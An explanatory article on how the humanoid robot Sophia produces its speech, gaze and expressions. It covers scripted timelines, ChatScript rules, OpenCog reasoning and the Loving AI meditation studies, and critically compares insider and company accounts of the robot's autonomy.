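# How Hanson Robotics' Sophia works: scripted speech, chatbot dialogue and OpenCog

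## What is Sophia, and who has described how it works?

Sophia is a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company. It began as a head and torso with an elastic face that small motors pull into expressions, and it can deliver a speech or hold a spoken conversation while looking at the person in front of it. The company first switched it on in February 2016 and showed it to the public a month later at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. Television interviews and conference appearances followed, and in October 2017 Saudi Arabia declared the robot a citizen. Its speech has come from three control systems: a timeline editor that plays back lines people wrote in advance, a chatbot that picks a response to what it hears, and OpenCog, a research system that combines a store of knowledge with programs for reasoning.

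The name Sophia covers a series of machines. Hanson Robotics counts 24 versions in the FAQ on its website, which carries a 2023 copyright date. The software has changed along with the hardware, so a description of how Sophia works applies to a particular year.

### The people behind it

David Hanson founded Hanson Robotics and designed Sophia. He studied film and animation, worked as a sculptor and at Disney Imagineering, Disney's theme-park design division, and received a doctorate in aesthetic studies from the University of Texas at Dallas in 2007. The fullest account of Sophia's origins comes from Thomas Riccio, a theatre professor at the university who had Hanson as a doctoral student and later wrote for his robots. Riccio's *Sophia Robot* (2021) describes Hanson modelling the face in clay in a rooftop room above an employee's apartment. Hanson's mother, Elaine, made the skin from Frubber,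 the company's patented elastic material, and dried it slowly in a hot-dog warmer.

Ben Goertzel, who had spent much of his career on artificial general intelligence and led the OpenCog project, was Hanson Robotics' chief scientist and head of software for a few years. He and Riccio differ even on how the company got to Hong Kong. Riccio credits a city-sponsored competition that came with cash and free lab space, while Goertzel credits investors he had introduced Hanson to. Both accounts may be true, with each man describing the part he was closer to.

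Audrey Brown, a former DJ, was the main author of Sophia's character until early 2018, working with Hanson and with Jeanne Lim, the marketing chief who later became chief executive. When they could not keep up with demand for appearances, the company hired more writers, most of whom, by Riccio's account, had never written a character or dialogue before. The writers built on chatbots and gesture databases that Riccio had developed for Hanson's earlier robots, so some of the conversation predates Sophia itself.

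### Chatbots, rules, networks and architectures

A chatbot is a program that answers what a person types or says. The word now suggests a program built on a large neural network, like ChatGPT, but older chatbots were mostly rule-based. A person writes rules of the form "if the input contains these words, give one of these replies", and the program picks the rule that fits best. Such a chatbot is predictable and stays on topic, but it can only say what someone has written into it.

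A neural network is a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts, using examples, until the network's outputs come close to the ones wanted. A network trained on text can produce sentences that nobody wrote, and nobody can point to the rule that produced them. Networks also do jobs unrelated to dialogue, such as finding a face in a camera image, so Sophia could use neural networks even if a human wrote every word it speaks.

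A cognitive architecture is a more ambitious design, for a whole mind in which memory, reasoning, attention and goals all work on shared knowledge. Goertzel built one, OpenCog, in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as a person can. A November 2017 Quartz article on Sophia described such a system as able to learn from one experience and apply the knowledge to a new situation. Nobody had built an AGI when Sophia became famous. Much of the confusion about Sophia comes from treating an architecture designed with AGI in mind as if it were an AGI.

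### Goertzel's accounts

Most of what the public knows about Sophia's control systems comes from Goertzel. Just after the Saudi announcement, he wrote an article for H+ Magazine about the software as it then stood, because people kept asking. Within weeks he also gave interviews to Quartz and to James Vincent, who wrote The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017). In mid-2018 Goertzel summarised the magazine article in a blog post and added that much of it was still accurate. He discussed the systems again in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020). The part about the robot is also available separately as AI Podcast Clips' *Sophia is not AGI*.

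As head of software, Goertzel was in a position to know how Sophia worked, but he also had projects to promote. OpenCog was his ("it's my thing. It's not his", he told Fridman, meaning Hanson). He and Hanson had also founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI programs, with the blockchain specialist Simone Giacomelli, and they intended copies of Sophia to become one of its user interfaces. When The Verge asked about the publicity, Goertzel replied that the benefit of massive international attention to a startup is obvious.

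Those interests gave Goertzel a reason to exaggerate OpenCog's part in Sophia's performances, but he wrote in 2018 that most public appearances had used the timeline editor or the chatbot, and that OpenCog was still mostly in research. He told Fridman, "There's a lot of AI in there. There's not any AGI in there." These admissions cut against his own project, so they deserve more trust than his looser remarks. For example, the British Council quotes him from the blog of Humanity+, the organisation behind H+ Magazine, calling Sophia "smarter than humans in some ways" because its brain was connected to the internet, but phones are connected to the internet too.

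His three most detailed tellings compare as follows.

| | Quartz, November 2017 | Goertzel, mid-2018 | AI Podcast Clips, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline editor | Recites preloaded text; machine learning fits expressions and pauses to it | Purely scripted; for speeches and the occasional interview with questions fixed beforehand | An authoring system; the robot is an outlet for a human's script |
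| Chatbot | Picks a prewritten response from what the person said and from outside data such as cryptocurrency prices | Picks from templated responses by context; sometimes takes a reply from an online source or generates one with an element of chance | Hand-coded rules mixed with neural networks that come up with their own responses |
| OpenCog | A "research platform" without witty lines, able to answer simple questions about its surroundings | OpenCog by name, mostly still in research | OpenCog, in use "sometimes", with more learning and reasoning |

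The three-part division stays the same across these accounts, but the contents of the parts change. In the Quartz version, the chatbot only selects responses. By 2018 it occasionally generates them, and by 2020 it regularly uses neural networks. In The Verge, Vincent, not Goertzel, described most of the dialogue as "a simple decision tree" in which the robot replies Y when a person says X. This fairly describes the typical exchange but omits the generated responses.

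Some of this drift is probably real change in the software, and some is a difference in labels. At a 2016 conference on AGI, Sophia's dialogue came largely from statistical models trained on the novels of Philip K. Dick. Goertzel counts that demonstration as OpenCog because OpenCog's dialogue system connected the pieces, yet in the same post he lists generating a reply by chance as something the chatbot does. So the fact that OpenCog was running doesn't imply that a machine composed the sentence, or the reverse.

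Goertzel, who ran the software, also said in the AI Podcast Clips interview that over half an hour he could tell which of the three systems was operating, but over three or four minutes he could not. A viewer of a television clip therefore has little chance of telling, and would need the script or somebody who was there to know where the words came from on a particular day.

### Riccio and the company

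Riccio had Sophia's scripts and had worked with Hanson on and off since 2005. He returned in early 2018 as creative director, worked only on Sophia, and left in early 2019. His article in TDR, an academic journal of performance studies, reproduces passages of Sophia's dialogue, names their writers, and quotes Brown, Lim and Hanson on how the work went. It is by far the best public source on who wrote what.

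Riccio is a weaker source on the software, as he admits, because he is neither a programmer nor an engineer. He copies his description of the three modes almost word for word from Goertzel's 2018 list, so Goertzel's blog and Riccio's peer-reviewed article count as one source on this point. Riccio also wasn't on the staff for Sophia's first two years, when Brown did most of the writing.

He is clearly sympathetic to Sophia. He regards the robot as a work of art and thinks it is a mistake to measure it against the best available AI. But he also asks in print whether he is "complicit in the ruse", and he reports facts that a publicist would leave out, including that the robot is fragile and prone to malfunction, and that it earned $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance.

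That income matters when reading the company's own pages. In its FAQ, Hanson Robotics describes several modes: autonomous conversation, lines from a team of writers, the latest research software, and trials of particular service jobs. The first three correspond well enough to the chatbot, the timeline editor and OpenCog, which mildly corroborates Goertzel's account. But elsewhere in the same FAQ, the company writes that the "Hanson AI OpenCog dialog system" drives Sophia's conversations, and that Sophia converses autonomously most of the time.

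Both accounts may be right, for different years. According to Goertzel, OpenCog had become stable enough by mid-2018 to control the robot in real time, and the company was building a new framework, "Hanson AI", around it. But Goertzel was still saying "sometimes" in 2020, and Riccio in 2021 called Sophia's AI "chat script–based". The FAQ also includes an invitation to brands to hire Sophia as a social media influencer and a claim that the robot learns from every mistake it makes. The insiders' signed accounts are a better guide where the FAQ conflicts with them.

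A second Hanson Robotics page, written in the first person as if by the robot, lists many methods, including symbolic AI, neural networks and expert systems. Sophia may well use all of them, but the list doesn't show which one chooses its next sentence.

The technical papers are more restrained, though they were also written by people who worked on Sophia. *Humanoid Robots as Agents of Human Consciousness Expansion* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, including Hanson, 2017) presents Loving AI, a project centred on Sophia that aims to have robots interact with people compassionately. In his blog post the following year, Goertzel wrote that the project's pilot study had used "a relatively simple chat-bot type control script", which worked fine for the narrow task of guiding a meditation. The company's *A Neuro Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (2020) describes a later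 framework, "Sophia 2020", as an early release of a platform for other researchers. Among other things, it offers them "character agent authoring tools", software that helps people write what the robot says and does.

### How much of the code is public?

In principle, outsiders could read Sophia's source code instead of relying on testimony. The common claim that about 70% of this code is open, meaning that anyone may inspect and reuse it, comes from Hanson's rule of thumb for his company's patents, designs, secrets and software taken together. Asked about intellectual property in general, he told Jewell (2018), in an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization, "Our policy is 70 percent open and 30 percent proprietary." Neither this interview nor an earlier one indicates that anyone had counted lines of code. In the earlier interview, published four months before as *Every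 Great Science Discovery, Invention, Is The Stuff Of Dreams* (Saez, 2018), Hanson gave the same split as his "general principle" but discussed code separately. He said that a release of code or designs could be 90% open, with most of the value in the remaining 10%. This second remark is more informative because it means that the open share could be large and still omit what matters.

Some of Sophia's code was open source. Quartz reported in 2017 that experts had reviewed it on the code-sharing site GitHub and agreed that the robot was probably best described as a chatbot with a face. Quartz did not name the repository. The most likely candidates are HEAD (Hanson Environment for Application Development), the software that runs the company's humanoids, and the code of OpenCog, a separate open-source project.

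Riccio says in a footnote that all of Hanson's software is open source, while the data and content are proprietary. "All" is hard to reconcile with Hanson's own figure of 30%, and Riccio is no authority on repositories, but he knows about the content because he wrote some of it. In a rule-based chatbot, the content is most of what an audience hears. Someone with only the engine could study how the program matches a sentence to a response, but couldn't see the responses or the script for a given conference. The speech recognition wasn't available to study either. Brown told Riccio that Google's servers turned the audio into text before Sophia's dialogue system received it.

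The reviewers' description still holds despite these gaps, because it concerns the kind of software Sophia runs, and they could read that software's code. We can't tell from the public code whether a particular joke came from the chatbot or from a script.

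## How does each of the three modes decide what Sophia says?

The three modes differ in how much the writers settle before anybody speaks to the robot. In the timeline editor, they settle every word.

### Timeline editor

In animation and video software, an author places events in order on a timeline. For Sophia, these events are sentences for a synthetic voice to speak and the movements that go with them.

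For a corporate event, according to Riccio, one or two writers worked with the sponsor and Lim approved the result. Hanson worked on the scripts for important presentations. The writers often reused material. Riccio prints a script for a November 2017 Ernst & Young banking seminar in which the presenter calls robotics exciting and Sophia agrees, saying that AI and robotics are the future "and I am both". IENE's *Meet Sofia, the Robot That Looks, Thinks, and Talks Like a Human* reports that the robot gave almost the same answer at a Web Summit in Lisbon when its hosts asked whether it ever felt emotion. That answer opened with the word "Exciting", which fits the presenter's line in the bank script but hardly fits a question about emotion, so someone had probably reused the line without its cue.

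Riccio wrote and directed a dialogue for a commencement at the Rhode Island School of Design (RISD), where Hanson had been a student. He rehearsed it with the school's president, Rosanne Somerson. Sophia asks when it can start as a student at "Riz Dee", and Somerson replies that there is an application process. The script presumably spells RISD that way so that the synthetic voice pronounces it correctly. Later Sophia mentions having searched the web and been impressed by the faculty. Riccio wrote that line too, so Sophia need not have searched for anything. Somerson's lines were also scripted, so Sophia didn't have to handle unexpected replies.

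The face has to move with the words, and one method is to put tags in the text. Riccio reproduces part of the file for Bina48, an earlier Hanson robot modelled on a living woman, where the writer inserted codes between the words for a yawn, a nod or raised eyebrows. The robot performs each one when it reaches that point in its speech. For Sophia, the machine learning that Goertzel described to Quartz matches the face to the words more automatically, though he didn't explain what examples it had learned from.

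Prepared lines are difficult to time when the other speaker is a live human. Hanson Robotics says that a "robot technician" moderates Sophia's prepared speeches, and that an operator and a manager usually travel with the robot. The company doesn't explain what moderating involves. It could mean starting each line by hand, or only stepping in when something breaks. Quartz suggested that the robot might sometimes determine when to speak.

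The clearest account of an operator at work comes from the 2017 meditation trials. Goertzel and colleagues watched a transcript on a laptop outside the room and prompted the robot to continue after noticing that it had said nothing for eight minutes. This is much less control than in teleoperation, where a hidden person chooses the robot's words during the conversation. Hanson's team has also used teleoperation. On AI Podcast Clips with Lex Fridman, Goertzel described a colleague controlling the company's Philip K. Dick android from another room, but he didn't describe Sophia's conversations that way.

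### Chatbot

Jim Edwards, the founding editor of Business Insider UK, asked Sophia some unplanned questions in Lisbon in 2017, with Goertzel as the robot's handler for the day. *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia* includes the question "Have you seen 'Blade Runner'?" Edwards didn't report which mode was running, but unplanned questions rule out a pure script, and the answers look very much like the chatbot's.

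Google's servers transcribe a question like that into a lowercase sentence with no punctuation, according to Brown, so in this case something like "have you seen blade runner". This text goes into ChatScript, the rule language and engine that she called the main hub for Sophia's verbal and gestural responses. A writer could cover Edwards's question with a rule like this one, invented here in ChatScript's notation:

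```
u: ( you * see * "blade runner" ) Do you mean the book or the film?
```

The letter at the start lets the rule apply to both statements and questions, which is useful when the incoming text has no question marks. The pattern in parentheses requires "you", "see" and the film's title, in that order. Each asterisk allows any number of words in between, including none. ChatScript reduces words to their base forms, so "seen" counts as "see". If the pattern matches, the program outputs the sentence on the right.

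This process doesn't require any knowledge of what a film is. The rule would also match "Did you see the man who hates Blade Runner?" and would miss "Do you know Blade Runner?" unless a writer had included that wording. A writer can attach follow-up rules that apply only to the person's next remark, one for an answer containing "film" or "movie" and another for "book".

Edwards's conversation followed this pattern. When he brought up *Blade Runner*, Sophia asked whether he meant the original book by Philip K. Dick or the movie. He answered "The movie", and it replied that it liked both, but that there were major differences in the story. Edwards was impressed, and concluded that Sophia was best at factual questions that a list can answer. A simpler explanation is that someone had prepared material on this topic. Sophia's writers had inherited material from Hanson's earlier robots, one of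 which was a likeness of Dick, so *Blade Runner* was an especially favourable topic.

Then he asked about those differences, and Sophia changed the subject to whether he had ever pictured himself hanging out with a robot. At another point he asked, "How do you learn things?" and Sophia replied, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?"

The Bitcoin answer may have come from a fallback line, meant to start a new topic when no rule matched, or from a rule that matched words Google had transcribed wrongly. Edwards didn't know what text the robot received. Transcription was a constant problem. Brown blamed it for most failures, said it favoured American English, and gave up on sentences with three or four clauses. Goertzel had the same trouble with Hong Kong accents and told AI Podcast Clips that the robot "always sounded stupid" because it wasn't getting the right text. Still, the fallback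 seems more likely here, since Sophia's answer to the follow-up about the film had been similarly evasive.

Hanson's writers planned for such moments. Riccio gave the company's Einstein robot a default line apologising for having been thinking about black holes. He says Sophia's backstory of being young and "still learning" made the stumbles seem endearing.

When several stored replies fit, the program also factors in how recently it used each one, to vary its answers. Some replies need outside information. Riccio says the robot can search the web to answer a question such as "Who is the president of Argentina?" Goertzel compared this part of the chatbot to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because it calls on other services in the background. Riccio adds that a word people use repeatedly can enter the robot's database, which would be a modest kind of learning, but he doesn't explain how this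 works.

Occasionally the chatbot generates a reply "stochastically", as Goertzel put it, meaning by weighted random choice. In a simple version, the program counts which words follow which in some body of text, then builds a sentence one word at a time, choosing common continuations more often. This can produce sentences that nobody wrote, including some that make no sense.

Whichever mode produces the reply, the last step is to speak it. *A Neuro Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* describes a version of the robot in which a custom voice from the company CereProc reads the text aloud. The voice software also supplies the mouth shapes and their timings so that the lips match the speech.

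### OpenCog

OpenCog keeps what the robot knows in AtomSpace, where several programs can work on it. *Enabling Cognitive Visual Question Answering* (Potapov, 2018) describes AtomSpace as a hypergraph, which is a graph whose links can each join any number of items instead of only two. A single link could therefore record that Ben gave Sophia a scarf by joining Ben, Sophia and the scarf.

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from these links. Each statement has a strength, roughly the proportion of cases in which it holds, and a confidence, which rises with the amount of evidence. In an invented example, AtomSpace records that 90% of the people at a conference are programmers and that 80% of programmers like science fiction. PLN can then estimate how likely a person at the conference is to like science fiction.

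The programmers contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining 10% of the audience count too, and for them PLN needs some background figures. Say that 10% of all people are programmers and 30% of all people like science fiction. Programmers who like it then make up 8% of the population. That leaves 22% of the population as fans who don't program, out of the 90% who don't program, or about 0.24. They add 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024, and the total comes to about 0.74. The general rule, with A for the conference audience, B for programmers and C for science fiction fans, is:

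s(A→C) = s(A→B) × s(B→C) + (1 − s(A→B)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(B→C)) / (1 − s(B))

The calculation assumes that programmers at this conference have the same tastes as programmers elsewhere, which might be false. It also produces only a number, 0.74. A robot could use that as a reason to bring up *Blade Runner*, but another program or a writer would have to supply the words.

A large knowledge store allows far more inferences than a robot can try while somebody waits for an answer. OpenCog's attention allocation deals with this by scoring each item's current importance. The score rises when the item comes up, and some of the increase spreads to linked items, so a mention of rain would also raise the score for umbrellas.

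OpenPsi handles motivation. Goertzel and colleagues trace it to a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which emotion is a change in how a system perceives, thinks and acts, depending on its urges and on pleasure or distress. They added ideas from the psychologist Klaus Scherer about how a mind appraises events against its needs, goals and values. In Sophia, these internal settings could change which action the software selected, or the robot's tone of voice. In September 2017 the team had yet to integrate much of this framework into the software that ran the robot.

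GHOST is the part closest to the dialogue. Authors write rules in it much as they do in ChatScript, but they can also tie a rule to what the robot perceives and to a goal, and OpenPsi can use these links to choose between rules. According to Osiris' *Plan*, an undated page from a project that hosts AI services, developers had connected GHOST to HEAD, Sophia's main control software, and used the combination for research, trials and some public events. Replacing the rules with PLN and attention allocation was still among the next steps.

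Goertzel singled out two modest demonstrations from 2016. In one, models trained on Dick's novels supplied much of Sophia's dialogue at that year's AGI conference. They could imitate his phrasing without inferring what the sentences meant. In the other, Han, a male-looking Hanson robot, used PLN to work through syllogisms, arguments of the type "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". Goertzel called the logic trivial and described the work as mostly an early exercise in systems integration.

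According to Goertzel, OpenCog had become stable as a real-time controller by mid-2018, after years of effort. But a controller can coordinate the robot's perception, movement and speech without much reasoning. Goertzel called OpenCog's role in a new round of meditation studies "not a highly sophisticated use" of the system, although it made that coordination more flexible.

Researchers were meanwhile trying to connect OpenCog to the cameras, so that Sophia could answer questions about what was in front of it, such as Potapov's example, "Sophia, is it raining?" The simplest approach is to run the image through a neural network that draws labelled boxes around objects, and then copy the labels into AtomSpace. Potapov thought this useful for finding images but insufficient for answering arbitrary questions. For example, a box labelled "door" gives the door's position, but not whether the door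 is open.

Quartz lists the question "Is the door open or shut?" under Sophia's research mode, which has no witty prewritten lines. A widely repeated description treats the robot's reply as a stock answer, but that seems to be a misreading of Quartz. A stock answer would become wrong when somebody opened or shut the door. Quartz didn't report how the software found the answer or how often it was right.

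### How often did each mode run?

Lim told Riccio that at first people scripted 90% of Sophia's events. As the software improved, Sophia moved to what Riccio calls a hybrid mode, which switches between script and chatbot. At a 2017 conference at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, the robot delivered a 20-minute scripted speech and then answered questions as a chatbot. Sophia could also operate without any script, as Riccio says it did at a 2018 session with the wellness author Deepak Chopra.

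This fits well with Goertzel's statement from the same year that most public appearances had used the timeline editor or the chatbot. He added that he and Hanson preferred the modes in which they couldn't predict the robot's next line.

He later gave a good reason why OpenCog was used so rarely. He told AI Podcast Clips that for a project aimed at AGI, he would have built a robot toddler that learned language from what it saw. But Sophia had to talk about sports, the weather or whatever conference had hired it, and it had no experience of most of those things, so prewritten lines were the practical solution.

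Whether the company FAQ is right that OpenCog drives Sophia's conversations may depend partly on what counts as OpenCog. If the company had moved its written replies into GHOST, OpenCog would be selecting them, but the FAQ would still mislead readers about who wrote them. The 90% figure, the only number in any of these accounts, covers the early events and comes without the underlying count.

### What has driven the dialogue since 2020?

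Before he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Goertzel spent a couple of weeks running conversations on a server between Sophia's chatbot, which by then was partly neural, and one that Facebook had released. Facebook's chatbot used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It produced a wider variety of fluent sentences, but Goertzel said "it rambles like mad". Sophia's chatbot was more repetitive but could keep a conversation coherent for much longer. He thought neither understood the conversation.

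This was one developer's impression of his own product, without a score or an independent judge. It's believable for 2020, though, because human-written rules are good at keeping to a topic. Language models have since become far better at this, so the comparison no longer supports using rules. Goertzel was also saving Sophia's side of the conversations as training data, which suggests he already had a more neural successor in mind.

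The arm controller paper from the same year calls the dialogue software of the Sophia 2020 platform a "neuro-symbolic AI dialog ensemble". An ensemble is a group of programs that each contribute to a result, and "neuro-symbolic" means that some are neural networks and others use explicit rules or logic. *Open Arms* (Hanson, Morales and colleagues, 2022) says that a rules-based controller governs the ensemble in the next platform, but it doesn't list the programs in the ensemble or explain how the controller chooses a reply.

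They do mention OpenCog, as one of several existing frameworks that don't have all the capabilities they need. This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ, which has a copyright date one year later, though the FAQ's text may be older than that. A company whose robot depended on OpenCog for conversation would be unlikely to describe it this way, but the description doesn't prove that Sophia had stopped using it.

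Atuhurra (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, includes Sophia among conventional robot designs rather than ones built around a language model. This adds little independent support, because Atuhurra's account of the dialogue closely follows *Open Arms*. Atuhurra also describes Sophia as perceiving the world partly through headphones. In *Open Arms*, the headphones belong to the human operator of Asha, a teleoperated nursing robot, so Atuhurra appears to have confused the two robots.

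*Sentience Quest* (Hanson, Varcoe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new architecture for robots such as Sophia that includes large language models. A rules engine in a fast layer handles reflexes and basic emotional reactions. In a slower layer, language models interpret what is happening, update the robot's emotional state and goals, and write a diary of events that the robot can look up later. Databases hold its goals, its picture of the world and its "story objects", which are structured records of experience. This design would considerably change the old division of labour, because a language model can compose a reply to a question that no writer foresaw.

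The team tested prototypes in controlled settings, in simulations and on robots like Sophia. These tests show that Sophia's research software included language models by 2025, but not what software the robot uses on stage, in 2025 or in 2026. Sponsors who pay for a speech may still prefer to approve the words beforehand.

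## How does Sophia follow faces and move, and how has its hardware changed?

One program chooses Sophia's next sentence while others find the person in front of the robot, point its eyes at them and move its face. Finding a face doesn't depend on understanding the conversation, so Sophia can make eye contact just as well while reciting a script.

### From camera to eye contact

The most detailed description is in *Sophia the Robot* (Šura, 2024), a master's thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague that Hanson supervised. Šura documented how the existing software controlled the robot's gaze, then rewrote much of it.

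The main camera, in Sophia's chest, measures depth as well as colour, so the software can calculate where a face is in three dimensions. A neural network searches each frame for up to 18 points on every body in view, such as the eyes and shoulders. To keep track of people as they move, a tracking program predicts where each person will be in the next frame and matches the new points to the prediction. If someone's face briefly leaves the picture, the software can still locate them from the rest of their body.

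Each eye also has a camera, but the eyes move too much and the cameras cover too narrow an angle to find people well. The eye cameras are more useful for fine correction. Once the robot is looking at someone, the software can check whether the face is centered in the eye camera's picture and turn the eye until it is.

To look at a new person, the robot moves its eyes first and its head a few milliseconds later, much as people do. It then adds blinks, quick glances away and small head movements.

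The choice of whom to look at is much cruder. On the automatic setting, the robot looks around at random until the software finds a face. If it finds several, it picks one at random and switches to another after a preset time. An operator can also pick a face for the software to follow, or turn tracking off and control the gaze directly.

Šura writes that Sophia's gaze usually needed an operator, who might point the robot at a camera or a member of the audience. A person may therefore be directing the gaze even when the chatbot is generating the speech. The operator's screen shows live video from the chest camera, alongside controls for launching a prepared performance or triggering a nod, a wave or a facial expression.

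This probably explains a story in *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human* (Greshko, 2018). The photographer Giulio Di Sturco recalled that Sophia didn't recognise his camera at first, but after three days "she kind of learned" and began to pose. He didn't know whether an engineer had changed the software or the robot had done some research online. Six years later, the standard software still tracked only people, and Šura had to write a new module to make Sophia notice a camera. An engineer or operator is therefore far more likely to have caused the change than research by the robot.

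Šura's module scores everything it detects. When somebody is taking a picture, a phone can start with a higher score than a face. The software subtracts points if the target is far away, off to one side, or has already been looked at for a while. It can add points if a person is speaking, waving or facing the robot. It estimates which way a person is facing by comparing the position of the nose with the midpoint between the eyes, since the nose shifts to one side of that point as the head turns. The robot changes target only when the new one outscores the current one by a set margin, which stops it from flicking back and forth between targets with similar scores.

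### Recognising people and estimating emotions

To follow a face, Sophia's software only needs its position. To recognise a person, it has to match the face against stored ones, and to estimate an emotion, it has to classify the expression. The software can do any of these without the others.

According to Riccio, Hanson's robots stored and recognised about 30 faces as of 2019. When a person came into view, the robot widened its eyes and tilted its head while the analysis ran, which filled the wait. If it found a match, it could greet the person by name. Thirty faces might cover the staff and some regular hosts, but Sophia would have recognised almost no one it met at a conference.

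Sophia tracked a Forbes reporter's face and imitated her expressions well, even as its speech recognition got her name wrong. In an article that Hanson Robotics excerpts on its website, the reporter, Zara Stone, writes that Sophia's eyes followed her and its lips moved when she smiled, but that it called her "Error" because it had misheard "Zara".

Goertzel told AI Podcast Clips with Lex Fridman that the software was also meant to detect when someone entered or left the room, and whether two people were together. But he said "there's always glare", however good the vision software was. The strong light common on stages can hide a face from a camera, just as a Hong Kong accent made the speech recognition fail.

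*Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, by Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, gives the best account of how Sophia recognises emotions. They trained a neural network to sort faces into happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral. It learned from 593 sequences of people moving from a blank face to a full expression, and from 28,709 labelled pictures from web image searches. On pictures held back from training, its label matched the human one 63% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. It did best on happy faces.

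That is useful, but more than one face in three is still misclassified. The labels also record how an expression looked to the people sorting the pictures, not necessarily what the person felt, so a polite smile would probably be labelled as happiness.

### How the robot mirrors an expression

Sophia can mirror a person's face without estimating their emotion. In a 2017 version of the software, the chest camera tracked the movements of a person's features, and the robot immediately copied them as closely as its face allowed. It also blinked and shut its eyes when the person did.

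In the 2018 version, the network estimated the person's strongest emotion from the eye cameras' images, and the software played a prepared expression of the same emotion at a similar intensity. The robot's expression peaked about two seconds after the person's, and the robot no longer mirrored blinks. Estimating emotion adds a way to fail, because if the network mistakes concentration for anger, the robot looks angry.

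The dialogue software changed from ChatScript to OpenCog between these versions, and mirroring worked with both. Mirroring could also run during a timeline performance, though the script's own expressions would then need the same motors. *A Neuro Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* describes software that blends movements from different sources. In that paper, the robot also takes gestures from a library based on keywords in the sentence it is about to speak, and random variation keeps a repeated gesture from looking identical each time.

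### The Loving AI studies

Mirroring was central to Loving AI, the project that used Sophia as a meditation guide. In September 2017, Goertzel and colleagues ran a pilot in Hong Kong with 10 people. Each wore a heart monitor, talked with the robot for 10 to 15 minutes, and filled in questionnaires about love, mood and resilience before and after. On average, they reported more loving feelings and a better mood, and their heart rates fell. The Institute of Noetic Sciences, a partner in the project, reports that every participant's heart rate fell, including that of a man who had written "AI IS FAKE" on his first questionnaire.

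The pilot had no matched controls, and the team called its results "preliminary and inconclusive". The fall in heart rate is particularly weak evidence that the robot had an effect, because sitting still and meditating would slow most people's hearts anyway.

The robot was supposed to pause after each instruction, then continue after a set time or when the participant spoke. In the best-known session, with the second-to-last participant, it malfunctioned and stayed silent for eight minutes. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, looked through the door's window and saw the man and the robot facing each other with their eyes closed. Engineers had added blink mirroring the night before, so the robot had shut its eyes when the man did. The man later described a transcendent experience, and Monroe suspected that the malfunction had deepened it.

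Monroe may well be right, since the fault gave the man eight minutes to meditate without interruption. But the robot's closed eyes, which so impressed the people outside, can't have contributed much during the silence, because the man's eyes were shut too.

According to the pilot paper, the robot's intelligence came from both ChatScript and OpenCog. But the published results support Goertzel's later account that OpenCog was used only in the follow-up, at Sofia University in Palo Alto. The results also list 26 participants for the 2017 experiment, so the team presumably ran more sessions after writing up the first 10.

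In the table, p is the probability of seeing an average change at least this large if there were really no change.

| | 2017, Hong Kong | 2018, Palo Alto |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 35 |
| Length of conversation | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Partner | Sophia | Sophia, an on-screen face with a voice, or a voice alone |
| Dialogue software | ChatScript | OpenCog |
| Pleasant mood | Rose (p < 0.005) | No significant change |
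| Loving feelings | Rose (p < 0.002) | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | Rose (p < 0.02) | Rose (p < 0.008) |
| Heart rate variability | Rose (p < 0.02) | Not reported |

Loving feelings increased in both experiments, which makes a fluke less likely. But among the people who talked to Sophia itself in 2018, only the rise in unconditional love was significant. The voice alone produced little or no change, which Mossbridge and colleagues took as a sign that the technology was responsible rather than the participants' wish to please. The groups were small, with about a dozen people each if the split was even, and a significant result in one small group but not in another doesn't establish that the two differ. Nobody meditated with a human guide or without any guide, so the study can't separate the robot's effect from that of the meditation.

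The emotion network's readings for anger and disgust fell over the 2018 sessions, but those for sadness rose. Hanson Robotics' *The Making of Sophia*, a series of posts on the company's website, reports the falls but not the rise. The rise may not mean much, since a network of this accuracy could easily mistake a relaxed face with lowered eyes for a sad one.

The same post says that people found conversations more pleasant when the robot failed to mimic their fear. This comes from a statistical model predicting the change in each person's mood from how closely the robot had mirrored each of the seven emotions. Seven predictors are a lot for what was probably about two dozen people, so the finding may not hold up. It is plausible, though, because a guide who looks frightened when you do is unlikely to calm you.

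### What are the 24 versions?

The company's FAQ counts 24 versions but doesn't list them. In January 2018, the Macau Daily Times reported about a dozen copies. By 2022, Hanson and colleagues were describing a robot they had supplied to a nursing project as the 20th unit of the Sophia Utility Platform, the company's name for its later research version. These figures fit together well if "versions" means individual machines, so the 24 are unlikely to be successive designs. Robots with different parts must have existed at the same time, so a film of one Sophia walking doesn't show whether the Sophia on a conference stage that week had legs.

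### The head and its heat problem

The 2016 robot had a head and torso, while most of Hanson's earlier portrait robots were only heads. Motors pull cords anchored at many points under the Frubber skin. Frubber stretches easily, so the motors need less power than they would with a stiffer material. Hanson told Jewell that the skin, the software and the mechanics for realistic expressions took about eight years to develop. Riccio counts more than 30 motors in the robot, many of them connected to the face, and in 2024 Šura counted 32 for the face alone. According to the FAQ, Sophia can make over 60 expressions, which is possible because the motors work in combination.

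These motors give off heat, as do the two computers that Riccio says the robot carried. Small fans blow hot air out through holes in the transparent skull, and there are more fans in the body. According to Riccio, Sophia could wear a wig or clothes only for short periods before it risked shutting down to protect itself. Writers also had to consider energy use when they prepared a conference appearance.

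Heat was only one cause of failure. Goertzel told the podcast that his first principle of working with robots was that "the robot is always broken". Julia Mossbridge, who led the meditation project with him, went into the pilot "praying Sophia wouldn't break down".

### Legs and wheels

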